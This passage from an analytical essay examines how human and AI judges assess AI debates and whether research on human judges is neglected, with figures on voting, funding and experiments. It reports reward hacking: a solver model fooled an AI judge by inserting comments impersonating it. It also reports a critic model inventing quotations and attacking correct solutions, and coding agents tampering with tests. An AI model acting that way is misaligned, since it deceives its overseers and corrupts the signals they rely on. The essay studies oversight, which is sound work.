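The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to having suitable data, because each participant answered 48 questions across four subjects. One could check whether the people who caught GPT-4's errors in surgery also caught them in law. But GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions, or about three per subject if the errors were evenly spread, which is far too few to measure anyone's ability to catch errors in a subject.

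### What a majority vote can do

Combining judges is cheaper than finding or training exceptional ones, and a simple mathematical result explains why it might work. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

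The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. At p = 0.6, the chance that the majority is right is therefore 0.648. Adding members moves this chance toward 1 if p is above one half and toward 0 if p is below it.

The last column of this table drops the assumption that judges err independently. Here the judges share a misconception that affects 30 of every 100 questions. Each judge is right 25% of the time on those questions and 75% of the time on the rest, so the average is still 60%.

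| Number of judges | Each right 60%, independent | Each right 45%, independent | Each right 60% on average, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 42.5% | 63.8% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 39.2% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

With three judges, the misconception lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, so an experiment with small groups would probably miss it. Larger groups can never exceed 70% accuracy, because on the affected questions adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. If a trained debater learned to steer towards the affected questions, voting would make the verdicts less accurate, since a single judge is right on 25% of those questions and a majority of seven on only 7%.

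Confirmation bias is plausibly one such shared weakness. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, it seems to have made people more confident in wrong answers. If so, giving confident judges more weight could make a vote less accurate.

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, aggregated its volunteers' forecasts and then "extremized" them, pushing the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. If five people each say 70% for separate reasons, their combined evidence supports a probability above 70%. Judges who have all read the same transcript mostly have the same evidence, so extremizing their verdicts would be harder to justify.

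### Juries of people judging AI debates

Carro and colleagues provide the main evidence on groups of human judges. For the voting results, they took people who had read the same debate separately, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant (p = .028).

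These figures compare the same groups before and after a debate, so they don't show that three judges beat one. Most of the rise came from the debate itself. Among the 216 people in the groups, 43 switched to the correct answer and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points for individuals. Voting increased the gain to 19 points, much as Condorcet's arithmetic would predict, because the average judge in these experiments was right slightly less than half the time before a debate and 59% of the time afterwards. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach about 63% by voting. So the vote itself probably added about four points, too little to distinguish from chance with 72 groups. Weighting votes by confidence led to the correct answer in a net two more groups.

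The theorem also predicts that groups do worse than individuals when their members are more likely to be wrong than right, and the results lean slightly that way. In half of the groups, most members began with a true belief about the general topic. After the debate, 83% of those groups were right, while individuals with a true belief were right about 70% of the time. In the other half, most members began with a false belief, and only 42% of the groups were right, slightly below the 44% for individuals with a false belief. A developer who doesn't know which misconceptions its judges share can't tell which kind of group it has.

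Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In a separate part of the study, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

This seems to conflict with the forecasting tournament, where teams beat individuals and people who commented more tended to be more accurate. But those teams had months to find and share news articles. Carro's participants had all read the same text of about 600 words and had agreed not to look anything up, so they had little to tell each other. Short discussions can help in other settings. Carro and colleagues cite work by Joaquín Navajas and others in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved their combined accuracy. However, much of the research on crowds concerns numerical estimates,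 where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Trial juries are closer to debate judges, but courts seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right, so real trials rarely show whether discussion made jurors more accurate.

Mixing people with AI judges brought no significant gain either. Another 105 people each discussed the question with two language models, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. The researchers had assigned each model one of the two answers to defend, so the discussion was more like a second short debate than a jury with AI members. Letting the models choose their own answers might have helped more, and Carro and colleagues cite a study by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts in which mixed crowds outperformed crowds of only people or only models. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make more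 similar errors than people do, so five such judges could be worth much less than five independent votes.

Carro and colleagues call their results on groups preliminary. They also note that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results measure average performance, not how well a jury would do against a debater free to search for claims that fool it.

Only one of Irving and Askell's questions about improving judges, the one about teamwork, has direct evidence, and it comes mainly from one study. There are a few incidental comparisons on selection and almost nothing on training or on transfer between subjects. This is partly because studies usually collect one verdict per person, which avoids practice effects but makes it impossible to see who judges well or whether they improve. An experiment could address all three gaps by having the same people judge dozens of debates in several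 subjects, training a randomly chosen half of the judges, and then testing everyone on a new subject.

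## Whether AI judges and automatic checks make human judges unnecessary

Finding and training better human judges would matter less if developers stopped relying on human verdicts, and for many tasks they already have. A computer can mark a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run a program against a set of tests. According to the Google DeepMind team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training on tasks like these produced many of the most impressive abilities of current AI systems. Where no such check exists, a second AI system can score the output. This method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human rater in RLHF with an AI judge.

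The team's case for AI judges is partly practical. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too much for a person to read quickly enough to supply a training signal. The team expects developers to train each generation of AI with rewards from the previous one. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the method, but wouldn't evaluate individual outputs. AI judges also improve from year to year. Irving and Askell expected experiments on people to stay relevant because people would not change, but that lack of change now looks like a reason to replace human judges with AI.

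### What a proof checker leaves for people to decide

The clearest example of software doing a human judge's work is the checking of a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper to referee. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

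Checking the code took about a day. Dozens of people compiled it, and several independent checking programs accepted it, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The volunteers followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement and not some other?
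4. Does the proof avoid relying on a bug in Lean?

Software can do nearly all the work on the last three. The first needs people who know what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a mistake in the formal statement could let a proof pass without proving the hypothesis. Here, experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The wording matters even when nobody has made a mistake. Alpöge announced a proof of a more general hypothesis, as Torres notes, but the joint certificate covers the ordinary one.

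This is close to ideal for human oversight, since people had to judge one short statement and could leave the 17 million lines to the software. But few tasks can be stated so exactly. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a coding agent, which should write maintainable code and should not tamper with its tests to pass them. A test score may miss both faults. The tests can also be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that transcripts of debates on an established set of programming problems exposed mismatches between the problems' requirements and what the tests checked, and the researchers built a corrected version. So an automatic check replaces human judgment only to the extent that somebody has correctly specified what they want.

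### How AI judges compare with people

Debate researchers began using AI judges as cheap substitutes for human participants. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used them on nine tasks with 128 questions each, making about five million calls to language models. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, it had a small advantage or none. The experiments with human judges show a similar pattern, but Kenton and colleagues still suggested studies with human judges for comparison.

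Rahman and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge debates as each of those people. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters were given the persona and 77.3% when they weren't. The human participants were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

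The persona judges' eight-point lead over people is substantial, but the personas don't seem to have worked by making GPT-4o imitate people. The persona judges agreed with the people on 66% of the claims, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a persona. Two judges who were right 77% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated. It is unclear why the personas helped. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the experiment didn't test a weak judge supervising a stronger system. Some of the claims may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since they came from published research.

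The Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is more relevant to advanced AI because the team trained the debaters to win. One Gemini model was both the solver, which answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout training, voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the answer key, which the team used only to measure the results.

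Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak.

| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
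|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic's two-point advantage closes about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer key. The stability matters more, as the team argues, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI judge can stay reliable when other models are trained against it, but the critic had faults. It won almost every exchange when it could write at any length, so the team penalised critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words. It learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because only attacks were rewarded. When the team deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The team accepts some dishonesty from the critic because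 users would see only the solver's first answer. It is less clear that a person could judge such an exchange, and no human experiment has used a critic trained in this way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* partly explains when a critic helps. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the three model pairings that met both conditions, judges did their own checking in over 90% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed after full debates. With the critic's help, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, judges did their own checking less often once a critic had spoken, and in one of these the rate fell from 82% to 31%.

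On the programming problems, adding a second adviser that also solved the problem and argued for its own solution did not close the gap with debate, so more argument from the same side did not replace a critic. The researchers suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on a critic. This is sensible advice, but five pairings are a small sample, and testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires an answer key.

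### Where AI judges fail

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debate about technology that their human participants read. Most of the judges gained little or nothing:

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
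| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically reliable. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising for human judges than for weaker AI ones. The gains from debate support this conclusion, but people in the main human experiment were right 58% of the time after a debate, and every AI judge in the table except Gemma did far better. But the models did well mainly because they already knew the answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge questions beyond their knowledge.

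The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing the models to hold a general belief about the topic, which was false half the time. Accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate raised it by 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but changed it little for the other three commercial models. Among judges with a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised people's from 20% to 44%. This comparison is hard to interpret because a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions.

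The larger danger is that training will teach a model to exploit an AI judge's mistakes. Wang's experiment, in which a judge's approval rose while correct answers became rarer, was one small example. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more extreme one. A small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its own verdicts. The rate at which it passed its own answers rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

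Zhou obtained such a large gap partly by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. If a is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the pass rate is

a·t + (1 − a)·f.

A judge can overrate a system only on wrong answers, so the pass rate can exceed the accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20 the gap could be at most 0.80, and it reached 0.74. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was above 0.80 before training, and the gap was only about 0.09. That is reassuring for tasks an AI nearly always gets right, but scalable oversight is mainly for tasks on which it may often be wrong without anyone knowing.

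Using several judges did not solve the problem. Zhou had models from three developers assess the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved, but they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, variety among judges helped. Panels of seven mixed models improved from 58% to 64% after discussing a debate, while panels of copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. Variety may have been more useful there because nobody had trained the debaters to fool the panels.

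Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1%, from 72% when it was only told to redo the calculation. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, and this judge rarely did, because it could solve about 93% of the problems that the trained model had got wrong. On a problem the judge can't solve, its own answer will usually be wrong, and it will reject a correct answer too. This method therefore needs a judge at least roughly as capable as the system it supervises on the questions at hand.

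### When people are the only answer key

When a task has no automatic check, it seems that testing an AI judge requires comparing it with people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for the task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. They wanted to know whether AI could take over parts of such research, and they treated the preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answers.

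Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

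Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, the best result among the models tested, and the other 18 did not clearly do better than chance. Part of the gap may be due to how the models interpreted the task. Both researchers and models were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time.

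The human standard is itself unreliable. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that agreement reached 68% among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, but these made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. Across all 353, agreement was 49%. Discussion and confidence together identified a small set of cases on which people agreed more often. The test leaves out the other cases, which may be the ones where a developer most needs a judge.

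Even 77% agreement is not 77% accuracy. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and each researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would score only 87% on such a test, because the remaining labels would be wrong. If the researchers share mistakes, the problem is worse. Should a common misconception make 30% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 70% and appear worse than the researchers. A model trained to match them would learn the misconception.

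When human judgments are unreliable, a model's low agreement with researchers might result from the model's errors or the researchers', and nobody can tell which from agreement alone. Unreliable human judgments therefore don't make AI judges trustworthy by default. Carrying out some of the proposals would provide outside evidence, though people would still have to decide how much the results mattered.

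A defender of AI judges can reply that no human standard is necessary, because developers could validate a judge on mathematics, code and other tasks with answer keys, and trust it to generalise. This reply has some force because the case for human judges needs a similar assumption. Researchers can measure people's accuracy only on questions with known answers, and must then assume that the skill carries over to other questions. In debate, it may plausibly carry over because a critic might reduce a vague question, such as whether an experiment is well designed, to specific objections that a judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests this as a hypothesis, but its experiments did not test it.

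The limited evidence doesn't favour the view that AI judges and automatic checks make human judges unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, yet they performed near chance on TASTE. Either their ability on checkable tasks did not transfer to judging research, or the researchers' preferences are a poor measure of how well a model judges research. For tasks without answer keys, the Google DeepMind team proposes using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth, which would expose errors that only a weak judge misses. However, Zhou found that wrong answers optimised to fool one model also fooled others more than three times its size, so a stronger judge's approval is not independent confirmation.

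If AI judges do take over routine scoring, people will still audit them, and an audit depends on how well the auditors judge. Suppose an AI judge approves 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. Auditors who catch 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly object to 5% of the right ones will raise 60 + 45 = 105 objections. The total is nearly right, but 45 of the objections are mistaken and 40 errors remain. A developer who knew the auditors' two rates could at least recover the true share of errors from the share of objections:

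(0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10.

Measuring those rates takes experiments on human judges. One way is to plant known errors among the answers, but people would probably catch planted errors more often than errors that had survived training against an AI judge. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers from a model after RLHF than before it, so a catch rate measured before such training could also be too high.

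## Who studies human judges now, and whether that amounts to neglect

Measuring how often people catch an AI's errors requires researchers who can run careful experiments on people, and OpenAI advertised for them in 2019. When the company announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, several of its researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and they were still meeting its leaders regularly.

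Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran the debates about physics puzzles that exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, a useful finding for a small programme. In a June 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said the problem was "discovered via actual human experiments", although it is easy to describe in theory.

Irving and Askell, who wrote the 2019 paper, have both left OpenAI. Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and then joined the UK government's AISI (*Why I joined AISI*). Askell moved to Anthropic and has worked mainly on the character of its Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired economists and other social scientists, mostly to study how people use AI and how it affects work and society.

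After the paper came out, few jobs opened for the kind of researcher it had asked for. In a July 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist who had run an experiment with thousands of participants, estimated perhaps zero to two openings a year. DeepMind had one at the time. An applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research on people. Gates thought readers had taken the paper's title too broadly, since the work needed a handful of people who could both program and run experiments, which most social scientists cannot do.

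The estimate is one person's impression of a tiny job market, and it is four years old. But Gates had almost exactly the training that Irving and Askell wanted, and still preferred other work. Gates had entered psychology to understand how people think, and did not expect to enjoy using people to imitate AI experiments. So a shortage of jobs may not be the only reason the field has stayed small.

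### The British government's programme

AISI has made the most deliberate attempt to revive the subject. Konstantinos Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on its alignment team, and Christopher Summerfield is a research director there and a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. With Irving and two others, they published *AI alignment is a human problem* in May 2026. Besides calling human judgments "strikingly under-examined", Voudouris and colleagues argue that alignment depends on these judgments at every stage, from choosing training data to supervising a finished system at work. They want a research programme on five bottlenecks in human supervision:

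1. biased and context-sensitive judgment
2. plural and contested values
3. limited attention and throughput
4. limited counterfactual reasoning
5. expertise-limited verification

Most experiments with human judges so far concern bias, as in Liu and colleagues' detective stories, or lack of expertise, as in Recchia and colleagues' legal questions. Attention and throughput also matter, because AI systems produce far more than anyone can read. A supervisor may also need counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if the AI had acted differently, to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

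The paper's claim of neglect also covers contested values, which more accurate judges of fact would not settle. The claim is therefore much broader than whether people can tell a true answer from a convincing false one, and it could be right about the whole programme but wrong about that question, or the reverse.

AISI's cognitive science agenda is closer to Irving and Askell's questions. AISI wrote it for applicants to the Alignment Project, a research fund that it set up in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The first part is about human raters overseeing a capable model that knows more than they do, perhaps with help from weaker AI assistants. Its questions include whether training should give more weight to confident raters, what people should ask the model to catch its mistakes, and whether raters tend to ignore their AI assistants or follow them uncritically.

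People can sometimes judge whether an expert is trustworthy from tone, confidence or crispness, without sharing the expertise. In its agenda, AISI asks whether AI models give off similar signals, possibly ones that researchers could detect by inspecting a model's internal workings. This question has had little attention in the debate experiments. Any such signal might stop working once developers train on it, because a model trained to win approval could learn to produce whatever tone its judges trust.

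The agenda's second part is for researchers to run oversight methods with human participants, and to have people play the AI's role where models are not yet good enough. Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, while people can keep up a debate for hours. If so, people are still better stand-ins for a future AI in a long debate, even though language models can now argue fluently.

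The third part concerns auditors, who judge whether an AI system is working against its operators. Automatic monitors would flag suspicious actions, and an auditor would have to confirm each one before anybody took costly measures. Nearly everything an auditor sees may be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare harmful case, and the auditor may never have seen the code in question. AISI wants trials of auditing methods and of AI tools to support them. Irving and Askell's seven questions are about debates and don't cover auditing, which may matter sooner than debate because developers could use auditors with current models.

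AISI's researchers have also tried to recruit from their own discipline. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop for cognitive scientists in 2026 and described it as "a call to arms". They wanted to discuss what AI should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how dealing with AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures. They point out that psychologists have studied biases in judgment for decades but have rarely applied the results to people evaluating open-ended text, which is what raters of AI systems do.

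The organisers marked three of the six planned talks as relevant to supervising stronger agents. Going by the titles, which include "Machines that care like us" and "Alignment as collective action", none of the six was about how accurately people judge an AI's claims. Cognitive scientists are becoming interested in alignment, but most of that interest may be in values and cooperation.

### What the Alignment Project paid for

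According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications to the fund's first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. New partners brought the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Not all of this money is for research on human judges. AISI lists cognitive science among the fields covered by the 60 projects, along with mathematics, learning theory and economics, but its announcement gives no breakdown by field. None of the three projects it describes is a study of human judges. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva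 Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. However, AISI picked these three to show the range of the portfolio, and they are not a representative sample.

The projects average £450,000 each. If one in ten were about human judgment, which is only a guess to give a sense of scale, the field would have gained about £2.7 million. That would be a lot for a subject in which some studies have used fewer than 25 people.

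The funding may not continue. AISI expected to open a second round of applications in the summer. The Alignment Project's website now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Who runs the experiments

Most published experiments on people judging debates or questioning AI advisers have come from universities and small research groups. These are the main ones since 2022:

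| Experiment | Year | People who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | 2022 | 194 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | 2022 | 16 |
| Bowman and colleagues | 2022 | 4 per task, two tasks |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | 19 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | 21 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 2025 | 68 |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversations with GPT-3.5 | 2026 | 192 |
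| Recchia and colleagues, research on GPT-4's answers | 2026 | 106 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | 369 |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | 507 |

The studies in the table included about 1,500 people, nearly four-fifths of them in studies published in 2026. The true total is somewhat higher because the table leaves out small pilots and related work, such as OpenAI's tests of AI critics that help people find flaws in summaries and code.

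Head counts are a crude measure because some participants did far more judging than others. Liu's and Carro's participants each judged a single debate, whereas Recchia's 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each, or about 5,000 in all. But the table gives a sense of the field's size. Gates's psychology experiment alone had more participants than all these studies put together.

New York University was the early centre of this work. Samuel Bowman's group there ran Parrish's and Michael's experiments, and Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* set out a plan for AI debates with human judges. A collaborator at Anthropic had helped write up the plan. The group later stopped trying to run debates about computer code. The university still has links to the subject through cognitive scientists such as Ilia Sucholutsky, who helped organise the workshop, and Marcelo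 Mattar, a psychologist whom The Alignment Project lists among its advisers.

More recent work is scattered across several institutions. Recchia works at Modulo Research, a small organisation that has also taken part in debate research. Rahman's team came largely from the University of California, Los Angeles, and included Julian Michael, who led the New York experiment with debating students. Brown University and the University of Buenos Aires also have groups, and Carro's team in Buenos Aires has worked on small grants. With so few teams, one person changing jobs could noticeably reduce what the field produces.

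The large AI companies still do some work on the subject. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind, which uses that term for scalable oversight. The company's published experiments on debate have mostly used AI judges, but AISI's agenda refers applicants to 2024 work by Sophie Bridgers and others at Google DeepMind on AI assistance for human raters. None of the three leading companies appears to have a public programme of human debate experiments like Barnes's. They do collect many human ratings for ordinary training, and they may know things about their raters that they have not published.

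### Resolution

The largest new source of money for related research is Resolution, a nonprofit. Irving, who has left AISI, co-founded it in 2026 and is its chief scientist. The other founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also from AISI's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers have joined them. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base grant and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving describes it in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* as its largest AI safety grant ever. The guess of £2.7 million for human judgment in the Alignment Project would be about 2% of the $160 million.

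Resolution's published plans do not mention experiments with human judges. Irving listed its first research areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", the clusters of traits that make a model behave like a particular character. The scalable oversight work is meant to combine complexity theory with experiments on debate and similar methods. Some of those experiments could involve people, but the emphasis is on mathematics and on having AI systems do much of the research. Irving's reason is that progress in theory may be easier to automate because a computer can check a proof. He described AISI's alignment work as partly a bet on building a field of researchers, and Resolution as "pivoting more to the machines".

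Irving still seems interested in human judges. In undated comments on an online forum, he wrote that he hoped to get more debate experiments with human participants started. He considered most experiments since Barnes's "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. He also called systematic human bias "a big issue". His example was that many organisations plan to have AI systems do safety research under human oversight, and people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

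Resolution has a small budget for grants to others, which it intends to spend on alignment research and shared research infrastructure. These grants could pay for human experiments. For now, though, the person who has argued longest for studying human judges leads an organisation with other priorities, and AISI has lost some of the people who ran its alignment programme.

### Small but alive, or neglected

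UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines an argument that debate could make a very capable AI safe. The argument depends partly on human judges, since the paper's summary lists "good human input" among the three things debate needs to give the AI the right objective. The other two are guarantees that training explores widely enough and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have worked on obfuscated arguments for years, and Resolution now has money to continue that work. Research on the human input consists mostly of the experiments in the table.

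Human judges also matter outside debate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that safety frameworks and regulations already in force require human oversight. Such a requirement achieves little if the person overseeing an AI approves its bad decisions too. The paper also argues that users' ratings are a poor guide to how well oversight works, because people like fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

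There is reasonable evidence that the field is small but active. More people took part in the studies published in 2026 than in those of the previous four years combined. The teams are more independent of one another than they used to be, and some have tested earlier claims severely. A government institute has written an agenda and found funding, for which hundreds of researchers applied. AI debaters have also made experiments much easier to run, since researchers no longer have to recruit and train people to lie. The narrow question of whether a debate improves people's verdicts on two-option factual questions no longer seems neglected.

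Yet the growth has been uneven. Almost no experiments with people have examined open consultancy, debaters trained to win against their judges, the training of judges, or whether skill carries over between subjects. AISI has asked for human trials of prover–estimator debate and cross-examination, but no results have appeared. Researchers usually study these problems with AI judges instead. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for one study, whereas the studies in the table had about 1,500 people in total.

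AI judges are cheaper than human judges, which explains some of that difference and is a good reason to use them first. But Carro's and Rahman's comparisons suggest that AI judges don't make the same mistakes as people, so lower cost may not be enough reason to use AI judges alone.

Researchers in a neighbouring field report a similar gap. Participants at the workshop behind *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) named insufficient theory of human–AI interaction more often than any other barrier to progress. They contrasted this lack of theory with the decades of research on how people work together. People who attend such a workshop are likely to think its subject needs more attention, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than the missing experiments.

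A better objection to the charge of neglect is that less may depend on human judges than it seems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods may fail on alignment research because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same flaw. Ten reassuring safety tests provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Even if people judge each argument well, they could then reach the wrong overall conclusion. This is a reason to fund work on other problems too, but the reliability of human judges remains just as important, since people would still have to decide whether the tests shared an assumption.

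The study of human judges looks neglected where the stakes are highest, in adversarial tests and on questions beyond the judges' expertise. Elsewhere it looks small rather than neglected. That assessment could change if AISI's grants turn out to include several large human experiments, or if AI companies have run some of the missing tests privately. Private results would help the companies that have them, but other developers and governments could not check or build on them.

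## Whether the work deserves more money and more posts

Anyone who asks for more money for experiments with human judges has to defend four premises:

1. Plans for overseeing AI still rest on human judgment somewhere.
2. The untested claims about human judges could change which plans developers use.
3. Experiments can test those claims in time.
4. The experiments will not happen without new support.

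The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the argument has about a 41% chance of holding. That could still justify funding the studies if they are cheap compared with what depends on them.

### Where people still have to judge

AI companies increasingly expect models to supervise models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving guessed that the leading companies plan to train a model to have a good character, use scalable oversight in which models supervise themselves, and monitor the model closely. If AI judges supply the training signal, a developer may never need a person to decide a debate.

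People still have to check the AI judges, confirm a monitor's alarms, and decide whether safety tests justify releasing a system. UK AISI's outline of a safety argument based on debate also depends on good human input. So the premise still holds, though in a different form from the one Irving and Askell defended in 2019. People will probably give fewer verdicts, and more will depend on each. One wrong comparison by a rater does little harm, but an auditor who wrongly clears a system may affect everything it does afterwards. This is a reason to study auditors and specialists more than people who pick the winner of a short debate.

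### Whether results would change anyone's plans

Developers may ignore what researchers find, because they are competing with one another and oversight that takes more human time makes training slower and more expensive. Irving told 80,000 Hours that all the leading companies already use some version of scalable oversight, but it is hard to point to a case where a finding about human judges changed what they did.

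Findings about the reliability of human judges ought to change some decisions. If auditors catch few of the errors that remain after training, a developer should limit its AI systems to work that software can check. If an AI critic helps specialists but not laypeople, the developer needs to hire specialists. Irving also suggests that governments could arrange a pause of a few months before companies train an especially dangerous model. Companies would then have time to use safer training methods that run two to ten times slower, and they would need to know which ones were worth the delay.

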